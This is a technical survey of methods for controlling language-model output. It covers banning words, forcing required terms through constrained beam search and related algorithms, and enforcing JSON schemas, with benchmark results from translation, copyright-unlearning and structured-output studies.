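*Negative Lexical Constraints in Neural Machine Translation* (Jon, Variš and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways to keep forbidden words out of English-to-Czech translations, using a model trained on 61 million sentence pairs. Two methods acted during beam search. One dropped partial translations that contained a forbidden word, and the other lowered the word's score. The third method trained the model on sentences followed by a list of words to avoid. The decoding methods did better at paraphrasing, while the trained model came closer to the reference translations when correcting an earlier attempt.

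On a set of news articles, the trained model avoided 91 percent of the forbidden words in the exact form listed. Another 25 percent appeared only in a different grammatical form, so about a third of the words still appeared in some form. Training on word stems reduced this share from 25 to 17 percent, but more of the listed forms appeared and the translations were worse. In one case, the model put an opening quotation mark before a forbidden word, which changed how the tokenizer split the word, so it no longer matched the token sequence on the list.

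In *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models*, Wei, Shi and colleagues (2024) compared ways a developer could stop a model from reciting protected text. They trained Llama2-7B-chat, a model from 2023, on news articles and prompted it with their openings. They tested a system prompt, Ippolito and colleagues' filter on copied sequences, and four kinds of unlearning, which is further training meant to make a model forget particular texts. Some unlearning methods borrow from preference training. One of these, NPO, uses the protected text as the rejected response, and is a baseline in *Avoiding Copyright Infringement via Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024).

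Wei and colleagues scored each method by how often its output was less similar to the original text than the output of another method picked at random. The best unlearning method scored 66 percent, the system prompt 54 percent, the filter 25 percent and the unprotected model 20 percent. Some copied text got past the filter because the model had added misspellings and extra spaces, as Ippolito and colleagues had found earlier. Unlearning lowered scores the most on questions about the articles' facts, which copyright doesn't protect. The score fell from 40 to 28 with the best unlearning method and to 17 with two of the others, compared with 36 with the filter.

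The ranking of the methods varied. When the researchers put the protected article into the prompt, as a search tool might, the system prompt did better than the filter on the 7B model, at 59 percent to 46 percent. On the 70B version of the same model, the filter did better, at 63 percent to 28 percent.

### Bans and prompts in the game of Taboo

Candussio and colleagues (July 2026) tested newer models on Taboo, a game in which a player must describe a target word well enough for others to guess it, without using the forbidden words on the card. They copied 194 cards from an Italian edition and gave them to gemma-3-4b-it and to OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which can write out its reasoning before it answers.

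The researchers compared four methods. The first was a prompt that listed the forbidden words and told the model to avoid them and anything with the same root. The second was a decoding ban on the fixed set of tokens described above. The third was a backtracking decoding ban, which checked the stem of each finished word and, if it found a match, returned to the word's first token and blocked it at that position. The fourth, feature steering, changed the model's internal activity. The researchers looked for a pattern of activity associated with each forbidden word and pushed the model away from those patterns as it wrote. The table gives the share of descriptions that followed the rules of the game.

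| Model | No rule | Prompt | Fixed token ban | Backtracking ban | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-4b-it | 34.0% | 91.2% | 98.5% | 96.4% | 55.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b without reasoning | 24.7% | 72.2% | 82.5% | 82.0% | not tested |
| gpt-oss-20b with reasoning | 34.0% | 97.4% | 92.3% | 87.1% | not tested |

The fixed ban excluded every forbidden word but still scored below 100 percent. Almost all the remaining failures were descriptions that contained the target word itself, which gives away the answer. The target wasn't on the ban list, and the prompts didn't tell the models to avoid it. Without reasoning, gpt-oss-20b used the target on 17.5 percent of the cards under each ban, which accounts for nearly every failure. With reasoning, it did so on 7.7 percent under the fixed ban and 12.4 percent under backtracking. On about 2 percent of the cards, it reached its 2,048-token limit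 before giving a description. In the backtracking runs, it also wrote a forbidden word on two cards and a related form on one.

These leaks explain why the prompt beat the bans for the reasoning model. With no rule to follow, the model leaked the target on 4.1 percent of the cards. The prompt lowered that rate to 2.1 percent, while the bans raised it. A likely reason is that the words on a card are the obvious ones for describing the target, so once the decoder has blocked them, the target may be the most probable word left. A model given the list in its prompt can plan a description that avoids those words. On the forbidden words alone, the fixed ban was still slightly better, with no violations compared with about three for the prompt.

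With reasoning on, prompting rose from 72.2 to 97.4 percent. Reasoning may not account for the whole gain, because the researchers discouraged repetition in the decoding settings only when it was on. The sample is also small, and prompting beat the fixed ban by only ten cards.

Steering was the least reliable method. It left forbidden words in 31 percent of the descriptions. Of the steered descriptions that human guessers saw, 45 percent drifted out of Italian, compared with about 6 percent of those written under a ban and none of those written under the prompt. But people guessed the target from 38 percent of the descriptions written under a ban and only 23 percent of those written under the prompt. Candussio and colleagues suggest that blocking words pushes a model toward more precise paraphrases, while instructions make it cautious and vague. The bans could also push a model off the subject.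 When asked to describe semolina, gemma-3-4b-it avoided every forbidden word but described a small, salty drop of liquid, like a tear.

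## Making required words appear

The insurer's disclaimer is an easy case because it always has the same wording and can stand on its own. The insurer's software can add it after the model finishes the reply. Other required words have to fit into a sentence. For example, a translation may have to use a client's own name for a product, and a program that pastes the name in afterwards will usually break the grammar.

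In *Lexically Constrained Decoding for Sequence Generation Using Grid Beam Search*, Hokamp and Liu (2017) measured the difference on English-to-German translations of text from software products. Inserting the required terms at random positions lowered the BLEU overlap score, on a scale of 0 to 100, from 26.2 to 25.2, while putting them all at the front raised it to 26.4. When a search algorithm placed the terms as the model wrote, the score rose to 28.0.

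### A beam for every combination of words

Ordinary beam search drops improbable partial texts, and adding a required word often makes a partial text improbable. *Guided Open Vocabulary Image Captioning with Constrained Beam Search* (Anderson, Fernando and colleagues, 2016) considers two simple remedies. A program could run an ordinary beam search and keep only the results that contain the required words, but if those words are improbable, the beam would have to be impossibly large. It could instead require the words at every step, but then it would reject every text at the first step.

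Their solution is to keep partial texts with different required words in separate beams, so that they never compete. In their example, an image caption must contain "chair" or "chairs" and also "desk" or "table". A finite automaton for this rule has four states: neither word, a chair word only, a desk word only, and both. The search gives each state its own beam and proceeds as follows:

1. Put an empty text in the beam for "neither".
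2. Extend every text in every beam with every word in the vocabulary.
3. Follow the automaton to find the beam for each result. Adding "desk" to a text that already has "chair" moves it to the beam for "both".
4. Keep the most probable few texts in each beam, and repeat from step 2.
5. Stop when the beam for "both" holds a finished text that is more probable than every unfinished one.

Alternatives such as "desk" and "table" need no extra beams, because either word leads to the same state.

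Anderson and colleagues used the method to make a captioning model name objects that its training captions never mentioned. It did significantly better than systems trained on the same object labels. When the required words were correct labels, the share of captions that people judged at least as good as a human's rose from 11 to 22 percent.

### Two words on the grid

Hokamp and Liu use fewer beams by counting the required tokens in a text and ignoring which ones they are. They arrange the beams in a grid, with a column for each step and a row for each count. A text can enter a cell in three ways:

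- **Generate:** a text from the same row adds a token that the model proposes.
- **Start:** a text from the row below adds the first token of a missing word or phrase.
- **Continue:** a text from the row below that is partway through a required phrase adds the phrase's next token. It can do nothing else until the phrase is complete.

Each cell keeps its most probable texts. The result is the most probable text that has reached the top row and then ended.

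Suppose a reply that begins "Your payout is" must contain both "now" and "pending". In the invented probabilities from the first section, the next word is "likely" with probability 0.30, "pending" with 0.20 and "now" with 0.06. The ban on "guaranteed" still applies, and each cell can hold one text.

| Required words so far | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | (empty) | pending now, 0.010 |
| 1 | pending, 0.20 | likely now, 0.018 |
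| 0 | likely, 0.30 | likely likely, 0.003 |

At step 1, "pending" and "now" are both candidates for the middle cell, and the search keeps "pending". At step 2, the model gives "now" a probability of 0.05 after "pending", so "pending now" enters the top row with probability 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.010. If the text then ends with probability 0.80, the total is 0.008. The only partial text still more probable than that is "likely now", which falls to about 0.002 when "pending" is added. The reply is therefore "Your payout is pending now".

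"Your payout is now pending" would have been better. If "pending" has a probability of 0.50 after "now", and the text then ends with a probability of 0.90, its total is 0.06 × 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.027. The grid discarded it at step 1 because "now", its only required word so far, was less probable than "pending". Anderson and colleagues' search would have found it, because "now" and "pending" would have had separate beams.

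Papay and Klinger (2026), in *Making Grid Beam Search Less Greedy*, confirmed that the grid tends to place common words first and leave rare ones for the end. They propose a small change to how the search compares two texts in a cell. It first multiplies each text's probability by the average probability of each required word the text still lacks, taken over all the positions searched so far. If "now" averages 0.02 and "pending" 0.10, the text with "pending" scores 0.20 × 0.02 = 0.004 and the text with "now" scores 0.06 × 0.10 = 0.006. The search therefore keeps the text with "now" and can go on to find the better reply.

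Papay and Klinger tested this with Llama-3.1 8B Instruct on CommonGen, a benchmark in which each task is to write a sentence that uses all of a few everyday concepts, such as "dog" and "throw". The correlation between how common a word was and how late it appeared was −0.28 with the ordinary grid and −0.06 with the corrected one. The corrected grid also raised the sentences' average log-probability by more than 1, making a typical sentence at least 2.7 times as probable.

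The grid also handles the length limit discussed earlier. In Hokamp and Liu's pseudocode, the search stops filling the lower rows when too few steps remain to fit in the missing tokens.

### One beam, shared out

In *Fast Lexically Constrained Decoding with Dynamic Beam Allocation for Neural Machine Translation*, Post and Vilar (2018) keep a single beam of fixed size and divide its slots among the rows, which they call banks. At each step, the algorithm collects three kinds of candidates: the most probable continuations overall, every extension of a text in the beam by one required token it lacks, and each text extended by its own most probable next token. It then sorts the candidates into banks by the number of required tokens they contain and gives each bank about the same number of slots.

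If a bank has too few candidates to fill its slots, the algorithm gives the spare slots to neighbouring banks. With five slots and four required tokens, each of the five banks starts with one slot. Early in the text, when no candidate has more than one required token, the banks for zero and one required tokens share all five slots. The algorithm blocks the end-of-text token until a candidate contains everything required. If a candidate breaks off partway through a required phrase, the algorithm marks the whole phrase as missing and lets the candidate continue, whereas Hokamp and Liu's grid forces it to finish the phrase.

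The table shows how the amount of computation grows if every beam has room for ten texts and each required word is one token. The figures are the largest number of partial texts the model may have to extend at each step.

| Method | Growth with the number of words | 1 word | 4 words | 10 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained beam search | exponential | 20 | 160 | 10,240 |
| Grid beam search | linear | 20 | 50 | 110 |
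| Dynamic beam allocation | constant | 10 | 10 | 10 |

With ten required words, constrained beam search needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 beams, one for each combination of words already used, and grid beam search needs 11 rows. Constrained beam search needs far fewer beams for a required phrase than for the same number of separate words, because the phrase's order is fixed. A seven-token disclaimer needs eight beams in either method.

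Running times differ less than these counts do. Papay and Klinger asked TinyLlama-1.1B for one-sentence stories containing five random words. In the worst case, this takes 32 beams with constrained beam search and 6 with the grid. The average times were 47 and 21 seconds, and the gap is probably smaller because a graphics processor can extend many texts at once. The corrected grid took 22 seconds. The work of calculating its estimates grows exponentially with the number of required words, but it doesn't involve the language model and took less than 3 percent of the time here.

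Post and Vilar's algorithm took about 0.6 seconds per sentence however many words they required, roughly three times as long as ordinary beam search. Keeping the time constant can lower translation quality, because a fixed number of beam slots must be shared among banks, which group partial translations by how much of the required text they contain. Ten slots, for example, can't cover 11 banks. When Post and Vilar required four random words from the reference translation and used a beam of five, the translations scored worse than those with no required words.

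Their examples also show what happens when a required word doesn't fit the sentence. The model translated a German sentence as "One should have been a high-ranking member from Berlin". When they required "weak", it wrote "One weak point was to have been a high-ranking member from Berlin". When they required "Hamburg", the model used it in place of "Berlin", which made a fluent sentence with the wrong city.

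### Looking ahead

*NeuroLogic Decoding*, whose logical clauses an earlier section described, also uses a single beam. At each step it prunes texts that can no longer satisfy the rule and those that rank low in probability or in the number of clauses satisfied. It then groups the rest by which clauses they have permanently satisfied, and fills the beam by taking the best text from each group in turn. A text with a rare word can therefore stay in the beam alongside one with a common word. The model extends no more texts than in ordinary beam search.

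The search heavily penalizes missing words but doesn't guarantee that they all appear. If no text satisfies every clause, it returns one that satisfies the most. On CommonGen, it raised the share of required concepts that appeared in the output from 82.2 to 97.7 percent for GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, after supervised fine-tuning on the task, and from 8.3 to 96.0 percent for GPT-2 without that training. Ten times as much training data brought only a modest improvement under ordinary beam search.

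Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2021), in *NeuroLogic A\*esque Decoding*, added an estimate of what comes next. Suppose the sentence has to contain "snow", and the model finds "summer" more probable than "winter" as the next word. "Snow" is much more probable a few words after "winter", so "winter" may be the better choice. For each candidate, the model writes a short continuation, and the search notes the highest probability that a missing phrase reaches along the way. It then ranks the candidate text *y* by

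$$f(y) = \ln p(y) + \lambda_1 \max_a \frac{|\hat a|}{|a|} + \lambda_2 \max_a \ln p(a \text{ within the next } \ell \text{ tokens})$$

where *a* is a missing phrase and *â* is the part of it that the text has just written. If the phrase is "apple tree" and the text ends in "apple", the fraction is one half. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each term counts.

The difference shows in the sentences. Lu and colleagues required "ball", "dog", "mouth" and "run" from GPT-2 after fine-tuning on the task:

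| Method | Sentence | Overall human rating, all tasks (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Grid beam search | A dog is run over by a ball and mouth agape. | 2.01 |
| Dynamic beam allocation | A dog is run over by a ball and bites his mouth. | 2.15 |
| NeuroLogic | A dog is running and chewing on a ball in its mouth. | 2.50 |
| NeuroLogic with lookahead | A dog running with a ball in its mouth. | 2.59 |

Constrained beam search scored 2.23. All five methods included between 97.4 and 97.8 percent of the concepts, so the ratings mostly reflect how well the sentences read. The lookahead requires extra computation from the language model at every step, so for GPT-2 without fine-tuning, Lu and colleagues tried only the version that needed the least.

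### Estimating whether the rule can still be met

Masking tokens can work badly when used alone to produce required text. In *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Kung and colleagues (2024) asked for a sentence ending in "in the park". A tool that only masks tokens produced disconnected words, then added the phrase after a full stop. Their own system, Ctrl-G, wrote "A man and a woman are walking in the park".

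Ctrl-G weights each possible next token by an estimate of how likely the text is to satisfy the rule if it continues with that token:

$$q(v \mid s) \propto p(v \mid s) \cdot r(v, s)$$

Here *p* is the language model's probability for token *v* after text *s*, and *r* is the estimate. Suppose a reply beginning "Your payout is" must contain "pending". That word satisfies the rule by itself, so its estimate is 1. If the estimate is 0.60 for "now" and 0.03 for "likely", the weights are 0.20 for "pending", 0.036 for "now" and 0.009 for "likely". These rescale to 82, 15 and 4 percent. A mask would have left "likely" as the most probable choice.

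The language model can't supply the exact value of *r*, because that would mean adding up the probabilities of every possible continuation. Ctrl-G uses a hidden Markov model, a much simpler text generator that moves among a fixed set of hidden states and chooses each token according to its current state. What it writes next depends only on that state, and whether the text will satisfy the rule depends only on the state of the rule's automaton. The program can therefore work backwards from the last permitted position *n*:

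$$r_n(z, a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a \text{ is a final state} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$$r_t(z, a) = \sum_{z'} p(z' \mid z) \sum_{v} p(v \mid z')\; r_{t+1}\bigl(z', \delta(a, v)\bigr)$$

In these formulas, *z* is the current hidden state, *z′* is the next one, *a* is the automaton's state, and δ(*a*, *v*) is the state it reaches after reading *v*. The program calculates the formulas' values before generation begins. During generation, it averages them over the hidden states that could have produced the text so far.

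A token that leaves too little room to satisfy the rule gets an estimate of zero, so the text always satisfies the rule within the length limit. A poor estimate can make the writing worse, but the text will still satisfy the rule.

For a 7-billion-parameter language model, Zhang and colleagues trained a hidden Markov model with 32,768 states, about 2 billion parameters, on 5 million samples of the language model's output. The same hidden Markov model works for any rule that an automaton can express. The time per token grows in proportion to the automaton's size, and an automaton for ten words in any order still has to distinguish 1,024 combinations. The computation therefore still grows exponentially with the number of required words, but it falls to the hidden Markov model, while the language model extends a single text.

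Ctrl-G included every required concept on CommonGen. Zhang and colleagues also compared it with GPT-4 at continuing stories and filling gaps in them, where the new text had to include given phrases, be a given length or both. GPT-4 met the requirements in 57 percent of the continuations and 36 percent of the insertions, while Ctrl-G always met them. People who didn't know the requirements rated GPT-4's continuations higher (4.40 out of 5, against 4.08 for Ctrl-G) but preferred Ctrl-G's insertions (3.67, against 3.44 for GPT-4). OpenAI has since released much stronger models, so the gap in compliance may be smaller today. In September 2026, Papay and Klinger described prompting as the most common way to direct a model's output, suited to cases where the instructions are easy to follow and an occasional failure is acceptable.

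### Writing the term into the source sentence

A translation model can also learn to use required terms that arrive with the input. Dinu, Mathur and colleagues (2019), in *Training Neural Machine Translation To Apply Terminology Constraints*, trained an English-to-German model on sentences with the German term already written in. For "All alternates shall be elected for one term", the required translation of "alternates" is "Stellvertreter". One version of the input appends the term:

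```
All alternates Stellvertreter shall be elected for one term
 0      1            2          0    0    0     0   0   0
```

The numbers form a second input that labels each word as ordinary, part of the source term, or part of its required translation. The other version deletes "alternates" and leaves only the German word. Dinu and colleagues inserted a term only where the reference translation contained it, so copying the term always helped the model predict the reference. The annotated sentences amounted to about 10 percent of the original 2.2 million. They left the rest without terms so that the model would also translate well when it received none.

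The terms came from Wiktionary, a free online dictionary, and IATE, the European Union's terminology database. No test term had been inserted during training, so the model had to learn to copy whatever term it received. The comparison was Post and Vilar's algorithm with a beam of five. The times are 99th percentiles, so 99 percent of the sentences took no longer.

| Method | Wiktionary terms used | IATE terms used | BLEU, Wiktionary | BLEU, IATE | Time per sentence |
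|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No terms supplied | 76.9% | 76.3% | 26.0 | 25.8 | 0.19 s |
| Constrained decoding | 99.5% | 82.0% | 25.8 | 25.3 | 0.68 s |
| Training, term appended | 90.7% | 92.9% | 26.9 | 26.0 | 0.19 s |
| Training, term replaces source word | 93.4% | 94.5% | 26.3 | 26.0 | 0.19–0.20 s |

The trained models were more than three times as fast as constrained decoding and didn't lower the translation scores. But they left out 5 to 9 percent of the required terms, which a client who insists on a product name may not accept.

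The 82 percent is surprisingly low for a method that is supposed to force the words into the text. Dinu and colleagues found that a beam of 20 raised it to 99 percent but made decoding drastically slower, and they gave no further explanation. Translations with the missing terms therefore existed, but the smaller search had failed to find them. Probably none of the five surviving texts contained the full term when the search reached its length limit, so the software returned one without it. Post and Vilar had reported that a beam of five always met the requirements in their own tests, so a developer can't rely on a published success rate for a new list of terms.

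The table also shows that the model used about three quarters of the terms without help. According to Dinu and colleagues, most earlier studies tested only sentences where the model's ordinary translation lacked the term. In real use, constrained decoding will often force in a term that the translation would have contained anyway or already expresses in another form. In one of their examples, the required noun for "arrest" was "Festnahme". The sentence already used the verb "festzunehmen", and constrained decoding added the noun, producing "Festnahme festzunehmen".

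### Terms that appear twice or in the wrong place

Hasler, de Gispert and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Machine Translation Decoding with Terminology Constraints*, found the same kind of duplication with constrained beam search. The search is given the German word to include but not the English word it translates. When required to include "Budget" in translating "It already has the budget", the model produced "Das Budget hat bereits den Haushalt", which means "The budget already has the budget". On their English-to-German development set, requiring dictionary terms raised the number of repeated seven-character sequences from 443 to 610.

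A required word can also satisfy the rule when it is in the wrong place. One German sentence meant that a trophy was the only chance to win something, and the required words were "cup" and "chance". The translation was "The cup was the only way to get something to win a chance". In another sentence, the program required "sign" or "signs" as the translation of "Zeichen". The phrase "sign language" elsewhere in the sentence satisfied the requirement, and "Zeichen" was translated as "characters".

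Hasler and colleagues tied each required term to the source words it translates. Their translation model calculates attention weights, which measure how much each source word contributes to the next output word. The decoder inserts a term only when the largest weight falls on the matching source words. It then sets the weights for those words to zero so that the model won't translate them again. The number of repeated sequences fell from 610 to 471.

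This change also made decoding faster, because the decoder no longer had to try every missing term at every step. With up to two terms per sentence, constrained beam search ran at 20 percent of normal speed and the new method at 69 percent. With up to four terms, the new method ran at 59 percent, more than five times as fast as constrained beam search. The new method scored slightly lower on BLEU, partly because the largest weight doesn't always fall where the term belongs. Letting the model write one or two extra words around a term brought the BLEU score back up but removed most of the speed gain.

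### Words that change their form

Fixed terms cause the most trouble in languages where words change their endings. In Czech, a noun's ending depends on its role in the sentence, so the form listed in a dictionary is often the wrong one. *End-to-End Lexically Constrained Machine Translation for Morphologically Rich Languages* (Jon, Aires and colleagues, 2021) tested English-to-Czech translation with terms from a Czech government database. The researchers split the sentences by whether the reference translation used the listed form of the term or another form.

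A faster version of Post and Vilar's algorithm produced the listed form 97.1 percent of the time when that form was the right one. The table shows the results for the other sentences.

| Method | Same form as the reference | Any form of the term |
|---|---|---|
| No terms supplied | 67.1% | 84.1% |
| Constrained decoding | 26.0% | 94.7% |
| Training with exact forms | 15.2% | 96.2% |
| Training with dictionary forms | 72.6% | 94.9% |

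Constrained decoding inserted the dictionary form whether or not it fitted, and BLEU fell from 36.4 to 30.6. Training didn't help if the model had learned to copy terms exactly. For the model in the last row, Jon and colleagues listed the dictionary forms of Czech words after each English sentence in training but kept the correct endings in the reference translation. The model therefore learned to adapt each term to its sentence. Constrained decoding ran on a model trained with less data, so its figures aren't strictly comparable with the others.

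The 72.6 percent understates how well this model did, because a translation can be correct without matching the reference. Jon and colleagues examined 100 of its supposed errors from the whole test set and found that 92 were correct translations with the right form of the term. None had a wrong ending, compared with 46 of 100 supposed errors from the model trained with exact forms.

Constrained decoding can also accept different forms of a required word if the constraint lists every form as an alternative. Papay and Klinger did this for CommonGen, where "run", "ran", "runs" and "running" all satisfied the same requirement. Jon and colleagues tested only single fixed forms. A longer list lets the search choose a form that suits the sentence, but someone has to compile it, and the search can still insert a term that the sentence doesn't need.

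The trained method can make a model depend on the supplied terms. After Jon and colleagues trained a model with terms for every dictionary word in the training sentences, it scored 16.5 BLEU when tested without terms, compared with 32.0 for an ordinary model. Leaving half of the training sentences without terms raised the score to 31.7, but the model then used 91.4 percent of the terms it received, down from 93.5 percent.

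## Holding output to a fixed format, and what the guarantee covers

The insurer's software can't read a claim record with a missing quotation mark, whereas readers can usually follow a translation without a required term. Masks suit fixed formats well because the rule covers every character, and a program can check each one as the model writes it.

### From schema to mask

Developers usually write such a schema in a standard language called JSON Schema. The insurer's might read:

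```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "claim_id": {"type": "string", "pattern": "^C-[0-9]{4}$"},
    "amount": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 0},
    "status": {"enum": ["pending", "approved", "denied"]}
  },
  "required": ["claim_id", "amount", "status"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The `required` line makes all three fields compulsory, and the line after it forbids any others.

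The engine, which is the program that computes the masks, first translates the schema into a form it can check character by character. Some engines write a regular expression and build an automaton from it. For the claim record, the expression could be:

```
\{"claim_id": "C-[0-9]{4}", "amount": (0|[1-9][0-9]*), "status": "(pending|approved|denied)"\}
```

The vertical bar means "or", the star means "any number of times", and the backslashes mark the outer braces as ordinary characters. Other engines use a context-free grammar instead. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) explains that the company chose a grammar to support schemas that refer to themselves, like the nested claim records described earlier.

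Generation then follows the masking loop described earlier, for which Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, give pseudocode. These are some of the steps for the claim record:

| Text so far | Some allowed tokens | Some disallowed tokens |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | `{`, `{"` | `Your`, `[` |
| `{"claim_id": "C-10` | `4`, `42` | `x`, `421` |
| `… "amount": ` | `1`, `18` | `$`, `"` |
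| `… "amount": 1800` | `0`, `,` | `}` |
| `… "status": "p` | `end`, `ending` | `aid` |
| `… "status": "pending"}` | end of text | everything else |

After `1800`, a closing brace would produce valid JSON, but the record would have no status. After `"p`, the token `aid` would spell "paid". That isn't one of the three statuses, so the model can't write it even if the customer's message uses the word repeatedly.

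### The guarantee and its conditions

The engine may allow an ordinary token only if the text including that token can still be completed to satisfy the rule, and it may allow the end-of-text token only if the text already satisfies the rule. If the engine meets both conditions and generation reaches a permitted end, the finished text satisfies the rule that the engine encodes, whatever the prompt.

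The condition on the ending makes the finished text valid, and the condition on prefixes ensures that the text written so far can still be completed as a valid record. Without the prefix condition, the model could write `"C-10x`, which no continuation could turn into a valid record, so the decoder could never stop.

This argument does not depend on the prompt, the temperature or the model's weights. Even an untrained model would produce a valid record if it reached the end, though the claim number and amount would be random.

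### Cut-offs, refusals and unmasked text

Generation often stops early because it reaches the limit on output tokens. If that happens after `"amount": 18`, the insurer has only the beginning of a valid record. A program that tried to repair this fragment could turn a claim for 1,800 into a claim for 18. OpenAI's and Anthropic's developer guides, both titled *Structured outputs*, list this exception. Both providers' software also reports why generation stopped, so the insurer can check the reason before reading the record.

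Raising the limit doesn't help if the rule lets the text continue forever. The expression above allows an amount with any number of digits, so a model can keep adding zeros indefinitely without breaking the rule.

JSON also allows any amount of white space between its parts. JSON mode, an older OpenAI feature, enforces valid JSON but no particular schema. OpenAI warns that in this mode, a model that hasn't been told to produce JSON may write white space until it reaches the token limit. This is probably because the model gives most of its probability to ordinary prose, which the mask removes, leaving spaces as the most probable tokens. OpenAI's software returns an error if the word "JSON" doesn't appear anywhere in a JSON-mode request.

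The insurer can prevent endless records by limiting everything that can repeat. If the engine allows one space after each colon and comma and at most seven digits in the amount, the longest possible record has 63 characters. Each token covers at least one character, so a limit of 64 tokens, including the end-of-text token, always leaves room for a complete record.

Providers also let refusals override the schema. When an OpenAI model declines a request on safety grounds, the refusal arrives in a separate field. Anthropic marks the response as a refusal, charges for it as usual and warns that the text may not match the schema. An insurer might get such a refusal when a claim describes a violent crime.

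The model may also receive a message that doesn't fit the schema. If a customer only asks about opening hours, the mask still requires a claim number, so the model has to invent one. OpenAI warns about such invented values and suggests telling the model to return empty values or a set phrase when the input doesn't fit. This works only if the schema allows those outputs. The insurer's schema doesn't allow an empty claim number, so it would need to allow an alternative such as `null`, JSON's marker for a missing value.

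Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and the mask may not cover that text. The October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Structured outputs* states that grammars apply to Claude's direct output but not to its thinking. The model can therefore reason in ordinary prose before it writes the record. If the insurer stored that reasoning or showed it to customers, it would have to check the reasoning separately.

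In 2024, OpenAI suggested putting the reasoning in its own schema field, before the answer field. The mask then controls the format around the reasoning but not its wording. Anthropic now warns that asking for step-by-step reasoning in a field may lead to a refusal, and recommends asking for a short explanation instead.

### When the engine enforces a different rule

The guarantee covers the rule as the engine encodes it, which may differ from the schema the developer wrote. Suppose the insurer adds `"maximum": 5000` to the amount, because a person has to approve larger payments. An engine that ignores this keyword could let an amount of 50,000 through without warning.

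An engine can also be too strict. JSON Schema accepts the three fields in any order, but the expression above requires the claim number to come first. This does little harm, because the insurer's software can read them in any order. Blocking a correct value would do more harm, because the model would have to write a different one.

Geng and colleagues collected nearly 10,000 schemas from real software and tested six engines on all but the easiest and hardest of them. They counted how many schemas each engine accepted. For each accepted schema, they generated one record with greedy decoding and checked it with a separate validation program. An engine failed on a schema if it took more than 40 seconds to prepare the schema or more than 40 seconds to generate the record.

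The table shows results for two groups: descriptions of software functions and their inputs, and long schemas from GitHub with 100 to 500 fields. Each percentage is a share of its whole group.

| Engine | Functions: accepted | Functions: valid record | Long schemas: accepted | Long schemas: valid record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 100% | 90% | 100% | 13% |
| Guidance | 98% | 96% | 60% | 41% |
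| llama.cpp | 98% | 95% | 61% | 39% |
| Outlines | 99% | 95% | 47% | 3% |
| XGrammar | 100% | 93% | 69% | 28% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 89% | 9% | 9% |
| Google | 86% | 86% | under 1% | not reported |

The first four engines are open source, and Geng and colleagues ran them with Llama-3.2-1B, a small model. OpenAI's and Google's engines ran with those companies' own models, so their figures aren't directly comparable with the rest.

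XGrammar accepted 69 percent of the long schemas but produced valid records for only 28 percent. The gap was even larger for Outlines, mainly because it timed out. OpenAI's engine rejected 91 percent of the long schemas and produced a valid record for every one it accepted. Geng and colleagues conclude that the commercial providers chose to support only the features they could enforce reliably.

The researchers tested more directly whether the engines block invalid output, since a single valid record doesn't prove that an engine would block every invalid one. They used the official JSON Schema test suite, in which each schema comes with examples marked as valid or invalid. They fed every example to the open-source engines one token at a time, as if a model were writing it. An engine passed if it allowed all the valid examples and blocked all the invalid ones. The suite sorts its tests by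 schema feature, and the researchers used 43 of these categories. The table shows the number of categories in which each type of failure occurred at least once.

| Engine | Couldn't process the schema | Too strict | Too loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 25 | 7 | 1 |
| llama.cpp | 37 | 18 | 7 |
| Outlines | 42 | 16 | 8 |
| XGrammar | 3 | 5 | 38 |

XGrammar processed almost every schema but was too loose in 38 categories. Guidance failed to process schemas in 25 categories but was too loose in only one. The insurer would be better off with an engine that rejects its schema than with one that is too loose, because a developer will see the error before launch. If the engine is too loose, only the model's training makes the record follow the part of the rule that the engine doesn't enforce.

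These engine versions date from late 2024, so the rankings may have changed. A developer can catch invalid records that an engine lets through by checking each finished record against the original schema with an ordinary validation program.

### Valid records with the wrong contents

A record can satisfy the schema and still be wrong. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (2026) measured schema errors and content errors separately for five small models on 14 tasks. Five tasks required JSON of increasing complexity, three required data that fitted a given schema, and three required calls to software functions. The last three involved extracting data from a business card, a receipt and a software log.

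Each model did every task without a mask, with Outlines and with XGrammar, using greedy decoding, for a total of 210 outputs. The content score runs from 0 to 1. For extraction, it is the share of values that match the expected answers. For function calls, half the score depends on choosing the right functions and half on including the required parameters.

| Model | Valid without a mask | Valid with either engine | Content, no mask | Content, Outlines | Content, XGrammar |
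|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 92.9% | 100% | 0.871 | 0.929 | 0.943 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 78.6% | 100% | 0.771 | 0.929 | 0.986 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.6% | 100% | 0.777 | 0.991 | 0.991 |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 92.9% | 100% | 0.929 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 100% | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

Without a mask, 8 of the 70 outputs were invalid. With the masks, all 140 were valid.

A mask can also improve the content score, as it did on the receipt task. Qwen3-0.6B and Phi-4-mini wrote prices as text, such as `"4.98"` or `"$4.98"`, where the schema required numbers. The masks forced them to write numbers. The prices were correct, and the content score for the task rose from 0 to 1.

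With XGrammar, each model's content score rose by almost exactly the share of its outputs that had been invalid, so the mask seems to have fixed those outputs and left the others about as accurate as before.

The mask couldn't correct a misunderstood task. One task required two function calls, one to search the web and one to send an email. Qwen3-0.6B called only the search function, with or without a mask, and the schema allowed this because the schema required only that there be at least one call. The model scored 0.2 on this task each time, which accounts for its entire shortfall under XGrammar.

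A stricter schema could require both calls, but they might still not be useful. With XGrammar, Llama-3.2-1B made both calls and included every parameter, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." The output still received full marks because it was scored only on whether the parameters were present. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) scores the accuracy of values as well as schema compliance.

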